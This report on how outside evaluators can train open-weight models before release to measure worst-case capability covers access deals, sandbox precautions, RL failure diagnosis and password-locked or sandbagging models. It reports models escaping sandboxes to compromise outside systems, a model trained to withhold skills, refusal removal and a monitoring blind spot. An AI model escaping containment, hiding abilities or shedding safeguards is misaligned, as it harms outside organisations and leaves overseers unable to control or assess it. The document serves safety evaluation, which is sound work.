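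A model whose original training data included the repair can reproduce it without looking anything up, which leaves no such trace. The tester can compare scores on repairs from before and after the end of the model's training data. A sharp drop on the newer ones suggests that the model had memorized the older ones. The repairs in SWE-rebench V2 date from 2014 to 2025, so a model released in late 2026 may have been trained on almost all of them.

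New or private tasks are the best protection for the final measurement. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes a collection of 21 tasks, 18 of which are unpublished but available to researchers on request. Each task also contains a unique string of characters, so that anyone can search training data for the task and remove it.

### Skill that does not carry over

A model may also learn real skills that apply only to a few projects, in which case its score rises on training tasks but stays flat on held-out ones. To detect this, the tester should hold out whole repositories. Bugs from the same project share code, tests and conventions, so practice on one makes the others easier.

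The model may also learn the scaffold it is trained in. Even without training, scores can differ a great deal between scaffolds. Qwen3.5-9B-Base solved 22 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks per attempt in one scaffold and 33 per cent in another, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base did worse in the second than in the first.

Zarov and colleagues tested several models in the team scaffold they had used to train their own. Their model did better as a team of up to nine than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, which had not been trained in that scaffold, did worse as a team on 12. It solved 47 per cent of a set of hard repair tasks alone in an ordinary coding scaffold and 22 per cent in the team scaffold.

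A tester who had seen only the second figure would have badly underestimated Inkling-Small, and an outsider can choose whichever scaffold works best. The tester should therefore keep at least one scaffold out of training and test both the original and trained models in it. If the gain disappears there, the model has mostly learned to operate one set of tools. The gain still matters because outsiders can use the same tools, but it is weak evidence that the model has become more autonomous in general.

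## Getting the weights and a safe place to train them

Even with a good set of tasks, an evaluator needs the developer's permission to train the model before release, because the developer has the only copy of the weights. The developer decides who may train the model, on which machines and for how long. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model, but the results can no longer affect the release.

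### Four ways to arrange the training

The evaluator can work inside the developer's own training system, use a fine-tuning service that keeps the weights on its own machines, or train a copy of the weights on a separate cluster. If the developer allows none of these, the evaluator can review a run the developer carries out.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator controls | What can leak | Main cost | Who can veto |
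|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own system | Data and reward, plus as much of the algorithm and as many checkpoints as the developer allows | The developer's methods and the evaluator's private tasks | The developer's GPUs and staff time | The developer, over access, staff and parts of the report |
| Hosted fine-tuning service | Data, reward and training loop, but not the weights | The evaluator's tasks, which pass through the provider's machines | Usage fees | The provider, which can withdraw access |
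| Copy on a government or rented cluster | Everything | The weights, before and after training | A GPU cluster and people to secure it | The developer until it hands over the weights, then only through the contract |
| Review of the developer's run | Only its own recommendations | The developer's methods | Several weeks of expert time | The developer, over which advice to follow and often what to publish |

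Training a model well is easiest in the developer's own system, because the software already works with the model and the engineers know which settings suit it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe how outside staff could work in a developer's offices with access similar to that of employees. They expect developers to worry about commercial secrets, including their reinforcement learning environments, and propose safeguards such as supervision, company-managed computers and limits on what evaluators can take away.

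Secrets can also leak from the evaluator to the developer. If an evaluator brings private tasks into the developer's system, the developer could later train on them, deliberately or by accident. It is safer to train on tasks that the evaluator doesn't need to keep secret and to keep the held-out tasks elsewhere until the final test.

The developer could also run the training for the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for alignment tests, in which evaluators supply the tests and developers run them on their own checkpoints. For training, the evaluator would give the developer the environments and a written recipe, then receive scores and logs. This protects the developer's secrets well, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to do the training thoroughly, and an outside test is meant partly to rule out a half-hearted run.

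With a copy of the weights, the evaluator can do anything an outsider could do after release. Copying Inkling's 1.95 terabytes would take less than half an hour over a 10-gigabit connection. Finding and securing a cluster is much harder, since full training of a model that size needs about 112 H200s. In its advice on full-access audits, the UK AI Security Institute does not say how much compute an auditor should have.

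Theft of the original weights matters less here than it would for a closed model, because the developer plans to release them within weeks. It would matter a great deal if the test persuaded the developer to cancel the release. The trained version stays sensitive even after the release, because anyone who stole its adapter could add it to the public weights. An adapter for Inkling with 1 per cent as many parameters as the model takes up about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

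For gpt-oss, OpenAI chose to have outsiders review its run. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI labs have the infrastructure and expertise the experiments needed, so it was more productive for assessors to check the method than to repeat the work. Most evaluators in 2025 did lack these resources. But this reasoning is hard to reconcile with the study's premise that an attacker with a seven-figure budget could do this kind of training, because an evaluator with the same budget should be able to do it too.

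The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with this explanation also restrict what an evaluator could report. They require assessors to get written approval before publishing, and they treat the outputs of models that are not yet public as confidential. After an open-weight release, the released model's outputs are no longer confidential under that definition. The outputs of a version the evaluator had trained probably still would be, because the definition covers unreleased "versions and snapshots". The evaluator could then discuss the original model's outputs more freely than the trained version's, even though the purpose of the test is to study the trained version.

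### How Tinker divides the work

Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, lets users write their own training program while the company operates the GPUs. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* describes Tinker's two main commands, `sample` and `forward_backward`.

An evaluator training a model on the date bug would start by calling `sample`. The evaluator's program sends the bug report and the scaffold's instructions to Tinker, whose GPUs run the model and return its next command. The program runs that command in a sandbox on the evaluator's own computers, adds the output to the history and calls `sample` again. This continues until the model submits a repair. The program then runs the hidden tests. After scoring all eight attempts, it calculates their advantages.

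Next it sends the text of the attempts and their advantages back with `forward_backward`. Tinker's GPUs compute how to change the adapter, and after the update the next samples come from the changed model. Tinker trains adapters rather than whole models, which lets it use GPU memory efficiently when many customers train at once.

Only text and numbers have to cross the network, while the weights stay where they are. In the earlier example, each update used 512 attempts of 50,000 tokens. That is 25.6 million tokens, or roughly 100 megabytes of text. The evaluator needs no GPUs but still has to run the sandboxes. If each sandbox gets four processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, as in the OpenSWE project, running all 512 at once would take 2,048 cores and about 12 terabytes of memory. Most evaluators would run them in batches and accept a slower update.

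Thinking Machines suggests hosted fine-tuning as a stage between offering a model through an online service and publishing its weights. Users choose the data, the loss function (the formula that training minimises) and the training loop, while the provider can monitor them, maintain guardrails and revoke access. This would suit a pre-release test well because the evaluator can do much of what the public could do with the published weights, while the developer can still decide not to publish them.

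Tinker opened as a free private beta in October 2025, with usage-based prices to follow. According to InfoQ, users could switch between models by changing one line of code, and the choices then ranged from small models to Qwen-235B-A22B, which has about a quarter as many parameters as Inkling. The company also published ready-made training programs, including some for reinforcement learning. Early users included Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley.

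Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites safety researchers to apply for up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for work on open-weight models. One suggested topic is how a model's worst-case risk grows with an attacker's time, data and effort. At November's rental price, $50,000 would pay for about 17,000 H100-hours, enough for nearly three of the example runs. The credits may buy less than that, because the provider has costs besides the GPUs. A grant could pay for a small, careful study, but not for the whole example project, which might need $85,000 to $400,000 of compute.

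Testers cannot imitate some attacks through such a service. Adapters are a weaker test of how well a model could absorb a large body of new documents. An outsider with the weights can also edit them directly, for example to remove a pattern of internal activity that researchers have linked to refusals, or merge them with someone else's modified version. Thinking Machines treats access to a model's internals as separate from fine-tuning access.

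Monitoring is another difference, because real attackers will face none. An evaluator who removes refusals looks much like a customer misusing the service, so the evaluator needs a written exemption. Without one, the test measures what a monitored customer could achieve.

Harmless training tasks might avoid part of that problem. One question in the Thinking Machines grant programme is whether a model can learn planning, tool use and subject knowledge separately and then combine them into a worrying behaviour that it was never shown. If so, evaluators could learn a good deal about a model's dangerous abilities by training it on ordinary software work and then testing it in the sensitive area. Kimi K3.1 Pro made a large gain on hacking tasks after training without the cyber data, which suggests that this is at least possible.

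An evaluator can use Tinker to train another company's unreleased model only if that company places the weights there. But any developer that trains models with reinforcement learning already has software to sample from and update them. Giving an evaluator restricted access to that software may be easier than moving the weights.

### What evaluators may do inside AI companies

Outside access to AI companies widened considerably in the autumn of 2026, though the change was not aimed at open-weight models. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators access similar to what employees have.

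Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into those categories.

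OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms and welcomes the programme, but argues that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised.

| Evaluator | People and time | Subject | Access described |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risk assessment | Internal tools, as for Anthropic's risk teams |
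| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models work covertly against their developer | Models, checkpoints, training data, test results, and compute for independent tests |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Sampling from checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, transcripts and selected tests |
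| Goodfire at OpenAI | Staff working inside the company | Analysis of models' internal workings | Model internals |

None of the access described for OpenAI's assessors lets them update a model's weights. METR's terms come closest because they let it design "elicitation experiments", a phrase that could cover training, but the accompanying access is for sampling from checkpoints and reading records. METR's position at Anthropic is more open-ended and could extend to training wherever the company's own risk teams train models for their tests.

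The agreements also have little to do with open-weight releases. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, and OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had also asked in September for tests of whether its safeguards can be bypassed. Those safeguards would not protect published weights.

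Charnock and colleagues go somewhat further, suggesting that evaluators could fine-tune intermediate checkpoints on invented documents to measure reward-seeking, a model's tendency to pursue a high score for its own sake. They aim to study alignment rather than skill, but a developer that agreed to this would have to settle most of the same practical questions as one that allowed skill training, including who may write to the weights and where the altered copy goes.

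Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of who can veto what. OpenAI pays for the compute, approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. In return, Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI turned down and how this affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. An evaluator who wanted to train an open-weight candidate could likewise ask for permission and publish the answer.

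Outside assessors need contact with staff more for training than for most other tests, because they will be using unfamiliar training software and will need help from the people who wrote it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

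Redactions could also be a serious problem. METR shared its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. A good training recipe, with its compute, rewards and learning curve, is that kind of information. The contract should therefore specify in advance which of these the evaluator may publish.

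### Fitting a training project into the time before release

In the United States, a voluntary framework offers the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The government can train the model only if that access includes the weights or a way to update them, and even then it has little time.

The example run on a model the size of Inkling took about 5,800 GPU-hours, or 4,900 with an adapter. A realistic project needed five to ten times as much. The table shows how long that takes if the GPUs run continuously.

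| Hardware | One run | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 24 H200s, adapter | 8.5 days | 43 to 85 days |
| 112 H200s, full training | 2.2 days | 11 to 22 days |
| 224 H200s, full training | 1.1 days | 5 to 11 days |

With 112 GPUs, computing alone would take between a third and three quarters of the 30 days. The small cluster could finish at most three adapter runs, which leaves little room to recover from a bad choice of settings.

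Choosing suitable tasks takes little machine time. Running the model eight times on each of 8,000 bugs would take about 730 GPU-hours, or less than seven hours on 112 GPUs. The staff's work takes longer, because they have to agree a contract, get the training software working, fix broken scorers, read rollouts and write up the result. A 30-day project is realistic only if the environments, the cluster and the legal terms are ready on the first day.

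Experience with other kinds of assessment suggests scheduling extra time. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its monitoring of internal agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating a security incident, but they needed six days and used roughly $400,000 of AI to analyse the records. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment partly because a fixed deadline discourages evaluators from investigating unexpected results. In a training project, such a result might be a sudden jump in the score two days before the deadline.

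The obvious remedy is to start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint shortly before release is too late to catch risks that arise during development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an assessment that was not tied to release dates. The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, and METR intended to repeat the assessment periodically. An evaluator with a standing agreement of this kind could train an intermediate checkpoint first, then repeat only the most successful recipe on the release candidate.

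Rehearsal is even easier with open-weight developers because their previous model is usually public. An evaluator preparing for Kimi K3.1 Pro could have built and debugged the whole project on Kimi K3 without asking for permission.

### Why the run itself is a risk

Evaluators deliberately train the candidate model to be more capable, often removing its refusals, and they do this by letting it act through tools. They therefore have to contain the model throughout training as well as in the final test.

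Reinforcement learning also reinforces any behaviour that passes the tests. If an agent passes by getting out of its sandbox and finding the answer, the update makes it more likely to do so again. The example run includes 256,000 attempts, so a behaviour that occurs once in 50,000 attempts would occur about five times.

AI companies have had several such failures. During an internal OpenAI test, models escaped their sandbox and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Charnock and colleagues, one of the main motives METR identified was to understand how the scorer worked. They also describe a misconfiguration that left machines in Anthropic's cyber tests connected to the internet. The models, which Anthropic had meant to isolate, then compromised the systems of three organisations. A faulty sandbox at Meta also let an internal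 model reach the internet.

OpenAI interrupted its training because of such problems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. A pause that long would take up more than a third of a 30-day window.

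OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the stronger defences, which include offline environments and several layers of isolation. OpenAI had its strongest models attack these defences, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

Most of these incidents involved frontier models, sometimes during hacking tests, and a model learning to repair date functions is far less likely to attack anyone. But the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, and a small evaluator could easily make the same configuration mistakes as the large companies. Evaluators also can't rely only on a clean alignment test before the run. Charnock and colleagues cite an experimental Anthropic model that showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated version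 of the Hugging Face attack, although the company's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment.

### Precautions for the run

The sandboxes should have no live internet connection. For software repair, the builder can download the libraries and documentation in advance to a local store. That store becomes part of the barrier, so the evaluator should check that an agent that took control of it could get no further. A hosted service needs a connection to the provider, but the sandbox doesn't, because the evaluator's training program can sit between the two, passing text to the provider and commands to the sandbox.

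Before the first rollout, a harmless program inside the sandbox should try to reach an outside address, and the run should start only if the attempt fails. Repeating this check for each new batch of sandboxes would catch the kind of misconfiguration that Anthropic had. Tasks that involve a code-hosting site, email or a customer database should use local imitations with invented accounts, so that a mistake doesn't expose real people or passwords.

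Before training starts, the evaluator and the developer should confirm that the developer's monitoring records the evaluator's rollouts. In METR's March exercise, changing one setting removed an agent's activity from Anthropic's monitoring, because the system covered only activity labelled as coming from a particular Anthropic product. An evaluator who brings their own scaffold into a developer's system could accidentally go unmonitored in the same way.

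The evaluator also needs a way to stop everything at once, and a named person who can use it without asking permission. Stopping the GPUs prevents the model from issuing new commands, but programs it has already started in the sandboxes keep running. This is easy to overlook with a hosted service, because the provider controls the GPUs and the evaluator controls the sandboxes. The stop mechanism has to shut down both, and the team should test it on a harmless run.

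Trained checkpoints and adapters should go into storage that only a few named people can open, and the team should keep a record of every copy. Ordinary training software saves checkpoints automatically, sometimes to several places, so the team has to know where they all are before it can promise to delete them.

The team should decide whether to delete the trained weights before training starts, when nobody is attached to the result. Keeping the weights lets others check a disputed score and compare the model with what outsiders achieve later. But it also preserves the most dangerous version of the model, perhaps in a file small enough to carry out of the building. A reasonable compromise is to keep one final checkpoint in the developer's custody until a fixed date and delete the others as soon as the evaluator has measured them. Deleting weights doesn't destroy the evidence if the team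 keeps the environments, settings and logs, because it can use some more compute to repeat the training. Those records need protection too, because someone else could use them to train the same model.

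## Running the training and recognising a failed run

A flat training curve can mean that the model has nothing left to gain from training or that the training software has a bug. To tell which, the tester has to work in a sensible order and record much more than the score.

### Before the training starts

Before training, the tester measures the model with the scaffold and number of attempts planned for the final measurement. Without this baseline score, the tester can't tell what the training added. Reading the failed attempts also helps, because a model that formats its commands badly needs different training from one that can't find the fault.

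The tester next removes the model's refusals, because the model learns nothing from a task it always refuses. A tester who trains the model only on ordinary bug repairs can usually skip this step.

Removing refusals can damage the model, depending on the method. Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying and preserved its general ability. Training on another model's answers is riskier. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary chat answers from a much smaller model. After 64 training steps, it found only 32 per cent of a set of hard-to-spot flaws in C and C++ code, down from 71 per cent. The tester should therefore repeat some general tests after removing refusals.

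The tester also has to choose a starting checkpoint. The obvious choice is the version the developer plans to publish, since outsiders will start from it too. It can already use tools, so fewer groups fail completely. But the developer may finish it only days before the release, so there is good reason to start from a near-final checkpoint, as OpenAI did. The tester should then also measure the final version without further training. If it scores clearly higher than the near-final checkpoint did before training, the trained result is probably too low, and the tester should repeat the best recipe on the final weights.

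A base model has no safety training to undo and may try a wider range of approaches, but it needs far more practice. In the data from Qin and colleagues, one base model recovered from failed tests half as often as the finished version. Training the base model makes sense if the developer will also publish it and the tester has the resources for a second run.

### From a small trial to the final measurement

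If the model almost never succeeds, the tester can first train it on demonstrations. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations helped weak agents most and did little for gpt-oss. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B without demonstrations on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates everyday apps by writing Python. The model's score rose by more than 50 points to 86.9 per cent, with more steps allowed at test time than in training.

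A small trial shows whether a warm-up is necessary. It also helps the tester choose the number of attempts per group. Pu and colleagues estimate this number, n, from the success rate p on the hardest tasks and the desired chance τ of at least one success:

n ≈ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

At a success rate of 5 per cent, a group needs about 32 attempts to have an 80 per cent chance of including at least one success. This figure is rough because pilots are small. Two successes in 40 pilot attempts suggest a rate of 5 per cent, but a model with a true rate of 2 per cent would do at least that well about one time in five. That model would need groups of about 80 for the same chance of a success.

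Finding bugs also takes the least compute during the trial. The tester can train a copy of the model on ten tasks that it solves about half the time. The reward should climb quickly as the copy memorises the tasks. If it doesn't, the most likely cause is a bug in the software.

The tester then tunes the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), the group size and the limits on attempts. Pu and colleagues limit the total length of an attempt but not the length of each turn, because a limit on turns would cut short the long attempts in which an agent recovers from mistakes. After tuning, the tester fixes the settings and runs the training at full budget, saving checkpoints.

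The last checkpoint may not be the best, so the tester compares checkpoints on validation tasks, which are separate from both the training tasks and the held-out test tasks. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true score of 50 per cent, and the tester tries each on its own set of 100 tasks. The highest score will be about 59 per cent by luck alone. Giving every checkpoint the same tasks reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The tester therefore runs only the chosen checkpoint on the held-out tasks, once, and compares its score with the untouched model's.

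### Reading the curves

During the run, the tester should plot at least six curves, including entropy and divergence. Entropy, the usual measure of how diverse the attempts are, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Divergence measures how far those probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The table shows typical patterns, though real runs often mix them.

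| Curve | Collapse | Stall | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Rises, then drops | Stays flat | Keeps rising |
| Validation score | Drops too | Stays flat | Levels off or falls |
| Attempt length | Shrinks to almost nothing or hits the limit | Hardly changes | Settles into the same routine for every task |
| Diversity of attempts | Falls close to zero, or jumps as the output turns to nonsense | Hardly changes | Narrows steadily |
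| Tool errors | Rise suddenly | Stay at the starting level | Fall in the training scaffold but not in others |
| Divergence from the starting model | Often jumps | Stays small | Climbs steadily |

Most training software also plots the loss, but this is a poor guide to whether the model is learning. The advantages in each group add up to zero, so the loss can sit near zero either way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends watching the spread of rewards and the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same reward.

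A stalled run can still change the model. When all the rewards in a group are equal, the task has no effect on the update, but any penalty for drifting from the starting model or bonus for diversity still affects it. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) found that these terms contributed about equally to updates from all kinds of prompt, while the task's contribution shrank as the rewards became more alike. The paper argues that this pushes the model towards stock reasoning that would fit any task.

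A repair agent in this state might start work on every bug by promising, in slightly different words, to reproduce the fault and make a minimal fix. Its entropy would look healthy because the wording varies. Wang and colleagues check for this by calculating which prompt in the batch makes a given piece of reasoning most likely. With 64 prompts, pure boilerplate would match the right one only 1.6 per cent of the time, by chance. A related measure correlated with final performance at 0.39, which makes it useful as a warning but too weak to predict the final score. Entropy had a slightly negative correlation.

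Falling diversity isn't always a bad sign either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), entropy fell when the reward gave partial credit and stayed high when it required an exact answer, but no run showed runaway updates. The study also plots how many attempts the software aborted and how many the model ended. These curves help explain changes in length, since attempts can get shorter because the agent finishes sooner or because its tools crash.

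Too little diversity becomes a problem when attempts at the same task are so alike that they all succeed or all fail. Pu and colleagues warn that this can happen when a run keeps returning to a small pool of tasks. They use each batch for only one update and add a light penalty for drifting from the starting model. Teams with plenty of fresh tasks often leave out the penalty, but an evaluator with a few thousand bugs may need it. Pu and colleagues also say that other teams stop early to avoid late instability, and that people then mistake the resulting score for the limit of what reinforcement learning can achieve.

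### When generation and training disagree

Some collapses happen because the program that generates attempts (the generator) and the one that updates the weights (the trainer) round numbers differently. The generator does its calculations in a different order to save time, so the trainer's update relies on probabilities that the model didn't use to generate the attempts. Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch with more precise arithmetic.

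*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch by using a generator that matches the trainer exactly. With an ordinary generator, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model improved at maths until about step 280, after which its validation score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching generator, the same model kept improving and reached 0.534. A tester who saw only the first run would have measured little more than half that score, even at the best checkpoint.

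The usual curves do not always show the problem. In a smaller experiment in the same study, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while measures of divergence between the model being updated and the version that wrote the attempts stayed nearly flat. The tester should therefore directly record how much the two programs disagree about each token, including the largest gaps. The average gap in this study was small, but in extreme cases one program gave a token nearly three times the probability the other did.

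The usual correction is importance sampling, which weights each token's contribution by the trainer's probability divided by the generator's. If the trainer gives a token 30 per cent and the generator gave it 20 per cent, the weight is 1.5. Capping the weights makes training steadier but leaves some of the error. In the smaller experiment, capping the weights and discarding whole attempts where the two probabilities differed too much came close to the results of the matching generator.

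A second kind of mismatch arises when the generator keeps using old weights, which is tempting with agents because their attempts can be slow. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the mismatch from rounding stays roughly constant, while the mismatch from old weights grows with every update. They trained a small model on number puzzles for 40 steps, starting from 8.2 per cent accuracy. The model reached 46.5 per cent with an up-to-date generator. When the generator kept its original weights, the model ended at 0.2 per cent without a correction and at 32.0 per cent with the best standard correction.

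Importance sampling stops working well when a few tokens dominate the update. Li and colleagues watch for this with the effective sample size, here written as a share of the n tokens with weights w:

(Σw)² / (n × Σw²)

If nine tokens have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 10, the share is 361 / 1,090, or about 0.33, so the ten tokens count as only about three. On a slightly larger model, training with importance sampling began to go wrong at step 11, just when this share fell below one half. Li and colleagues send the generator new model weights when the share falls below that level.

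| Cause of the mismatch | Known fix |
|---|---|
| The two programs round differently | Matching calculations, a number format with finer rounding, or importance sampling |
| The generator uses old weights | More frequent copying of new weights, or a limit on how old an attempt may be |
| The generator reports probabilities from before it filtered out unlikely tokens | Reporting the probabilities it actually used |
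| The training program leaves slow attempts for a later batch, so quick ones dominate | Filling each batch without regard to how the attempts turned out |
| The software converts text back into tokens | Keeping the original tokens |

Rounding is a particular concern for large open-weight models. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the mismatch between training and inference is especially severe in mixture-of-experts models such as Inkling. In these models, the generator and the training program can send the same token to different experts. One fix is to record the generator's choice of experts and reuse it in the update.

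The problem in the last row of the table mainly affects agents. The software has to turn the model's tokens into text to identify which tool the model called. If the software later turns the text back into tokens, a word the model generated as two tokens may become one, and the update then reinforces a token the model never generated. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives unexplained spikes in the loss as a symptom.

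The fix is to keep the original tokens and convert only the tool's reply to tokens. This works only if adding a reply leaves the earlier conversation unchanged. Of 19 model families that Hugging Face checked, only Qwen3 didn't meet this condition, and changing one line fixed it. Keeping the tokens also lets the trainer tell which parts came from tools and leave them out, so the model doesn't learn to imitate test output. Agents that summarise their earlier work to save space are a harder problem, because the trainer can use only the tokens written after the last summary.

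### Testing the recipe on another model

A run without these faults can still use a recipe that brings out little of a model's capability. The simplest control is to apply the recipe to a model that others have already shown can be improved, such as the Qwen model that Golubev and colleagues raised from 11 to 39 per cent on software repair. If the tester's recipe raises that model from 11 to only 13 per cent, a flat curve for the candidate is weak evidence that the candidate has reached its limit. The control should also resemble the candidate, since software that works with a small model may fail with a large mixture-of-experts model.

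A stricter control is to hide a skill in a model and then try to recover it, because the tester knows how much skill there is to recover. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For programming, they had a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitate Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion. They then tried to recover the skill without the password.

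On tasks that needed long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden skill, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from the weaker Llama 7B lifted the locked models above Llama 7B's own level, but often left them far below their real ability no matter how many were used. A tester who starts by training on a weaker model's demonstrations should therefore follow with reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this combination often worked in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

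They also tried to recover the skills using only a right-or-wrong score. In one method, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the skill in programming and in explaining faults in code. It did much worse in maths, because the model being imitated was so poor at maths that the locked model rarely wrote a correct answer to train on. When the locked model produced only random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

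*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) used circuit breaking to make the skill harder to recover, which also changes the model's internal activity when the password is missing. According to Finke and colleagues' summary, prompting could not recover the programming skill, but fine-tuning could.

Work in 2026 covers cases where the tester has neither the password nor good demonstrations. Finke and colleagues report that Ryd and colleagues recovered almost all of the hidden performance by training on a weak model's annotated work, then using the weak model to score answers during reinforcement learning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method that compares a locked model's normal behaviour with its behaviour when someone else writes the start of its answer. The method partly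 restores the hidden skill and helps locate the parts of the network involved in hiding it.

Finke and colleagues built a tougher test by training a model to keep withholding the hard flaws in code even after simulated attempts to retrain it. The table shows the share of those flaws that each of three versions of the model reported.

| Version | Before further training | After 64 steps on unrelated chat | After 2 steps on a weaker model's answers to the same task |
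|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with nothing hidden | 71.2% | 32.0% | 23.5% |
| Password-locked | 0.7% | 31.4% | 61.4% |
| Trained to resist | 0.0% | 3.3% | 7.8% |

The unrelated chat training essentially removed the password lock, but it also damaged the skill underneath, cutting the original model's score to 32.0 per cent. Without the original's score in the first row, a tester would have seen the locked version apparently recover less than half of its skill and blamed the lock. Every hidden-skill test should therefore include an unlocked copy that goes through the same training.

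These experiments show whether a recipe can recover a skill the model already has, but not whether it can teach a new one. A capable model might also resist training in ways these artificial examples don't capture.

### Why stopping early misleads

The model trained to resist also shows that a short run can be misleading. It reported at most 14 per cent of the hard flaws through 384 steps of unrelated chat training, then 40 per cent at 512 steps. With further training, its output became incoherent.

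*A Few Steps Further* looks for the same effect in defences against harmful fine-tuning. It applies six defences to each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacks every combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each attack makes three passes (epochs) through 9,000 harmful examples, in 3,375 updates. At 21 checkpoints, an automated judge scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how useful the model's answers to harmful requests are.

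All 72 models were more harmful at the end of training than at the start, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaging 0.372. The defences made almost no lasting difference on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and an undefended copy finished at 0.528.

In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, but a very short test could still have missed the rise. The learning rate climbed to its full value over the first 337 updates, so a tester who stopped after 100 would have trained at less than a third of that value.

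One defence kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout for Zephyr, one of the four models, but from the start the defended model was much worse at general tasks than the undefended one. With the same defence, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while its general test score dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. A tester who looked only at the last checkpoint would have missed both the peak in harmfulness and the drop in the general score.

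The study ran each combination only once and for only three epochs, so the successful defence might fail with more training. Because it measures compliance after training on fixed examples, its results can't predict how many updates an agent needs to learn a skill. But its recommendations to keep measuring as training continues and to put an undefended model through the same attack also suit skill training. It also cites an older rule from research on adversarial attacks, to double the number of steps and check that the result doesn't change.

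### A flat curve after 200 updates

Suppose a tester has completed 200 of the 500 updates in the software repair example, using about 2,300 of the 5,800 GPU-hours. The agent solved 20 per cent of 200 validation tasks at the start and now solves 21 per cent. With one attempt per task, each score has a standard error of almost 3 points, so a 1-point gain is not clear evidence of improvement. Stopping now would save about $10,000 in H100 time. Four checks help the tester decide whether to stop.

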